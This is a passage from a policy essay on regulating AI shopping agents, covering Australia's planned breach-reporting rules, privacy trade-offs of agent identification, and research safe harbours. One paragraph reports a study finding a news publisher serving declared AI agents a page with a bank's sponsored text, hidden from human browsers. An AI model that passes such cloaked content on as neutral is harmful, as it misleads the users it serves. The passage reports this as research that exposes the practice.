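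Australia plans to put more of the responsibility on developers. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reported the plans in November 2026, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says they include "significant penalties". Officials are also considering criminal law changes for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

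Heavy penalties could create a disclosure problem like the one with declared agents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records. A company that expects to be prosecuted for whatever it finds has a reason to search less carefully. Hiding a breach or delaying the report should therefore carry a much larger penalty than a breach the company finds and reports quickly.

### Privacy, journalism and research

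A record of which agent acted for whom also shows what people considered buying. A shop now learns fairly little about someone who compares prices without logging in. If every agent had to reveal its user's identity, the shop would know who the user was before she chose anything, and could use that to set her price.

As a compromise, the shop could be shown only a random number for each errand. The agent's provider would record which user each number belonged to and reveal it only under a court order. The shop could still report a faulty errand and have it stopped. But the provider would hold a history of the user's errands across every site. Keeping that history for months would allow the kind of review that uncovered the Medicare breach, but would also make a leak much more damaging.

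Rules on identification can also protect platforms from scrutiny. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2025) explained in its brief in Ryanair's appeal that journalists create test accounts that differ by race, sex or another characteristic, then compare how a business treats them. The brief cites such work, which found that Airbnb hosts were less likely to accept guests with "black-sounding names". A rule of one verified person per account, which makes Nike's prize draws fairer, would prevent many of these tests.

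Requiring software to declare itself helps sites oversee agents, but it can also prevent journalists and others from checking on a site, because the site can show declared software a different page. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* found a major news publisher that sent declared AI agents a page containing a bank's sponsored text. People using browsers didn't get that text, and neither did a program claiming to be Google's crawler. The researchers noticed only because they had also visited the site while claiming to be an ordinary browser.

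Users' consent doesn't necessarily protect such research. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to a New York University project on political advertising, even though the project's volunteers had given it access to their own accounts. A personal shopping agent has much the same kind of permission from its user. The Reporters Committee warned that the lower court's reasoning in the Ryanair case would let the website under investigation decide whether the investigation was legal.

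Regulators rely on outside investigations too. In its brief in Perplexity's appeal, the ACLU notes that the US housing department sued Facebook over its advertising after nearly three years of scrutiny that began with a ProPublica investigation. Shopping agents will need similar checks. A researcher who wants to know whether Amazon's own assistant steers people towards more expensive products may have to ask it thousands of questions from many accounts, which looks a lot like what a bot operator does.

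The Knight Institute, which joined the ACLU's brief, has proposed that Congress create a safe harbour, a legal protection for research that serves the public interest and respects privacy. The safe harbour would have to cover contract claims as well as hacking claims to be useful against platforms such as Amazon. Even then, it would only protect researchers from lawsuits, and a site could still block their software. A stronger law could require the largest platforms to tolerate up to a set number of test accounts, without being told which ones they were, from researchers who had registered with an independent body.
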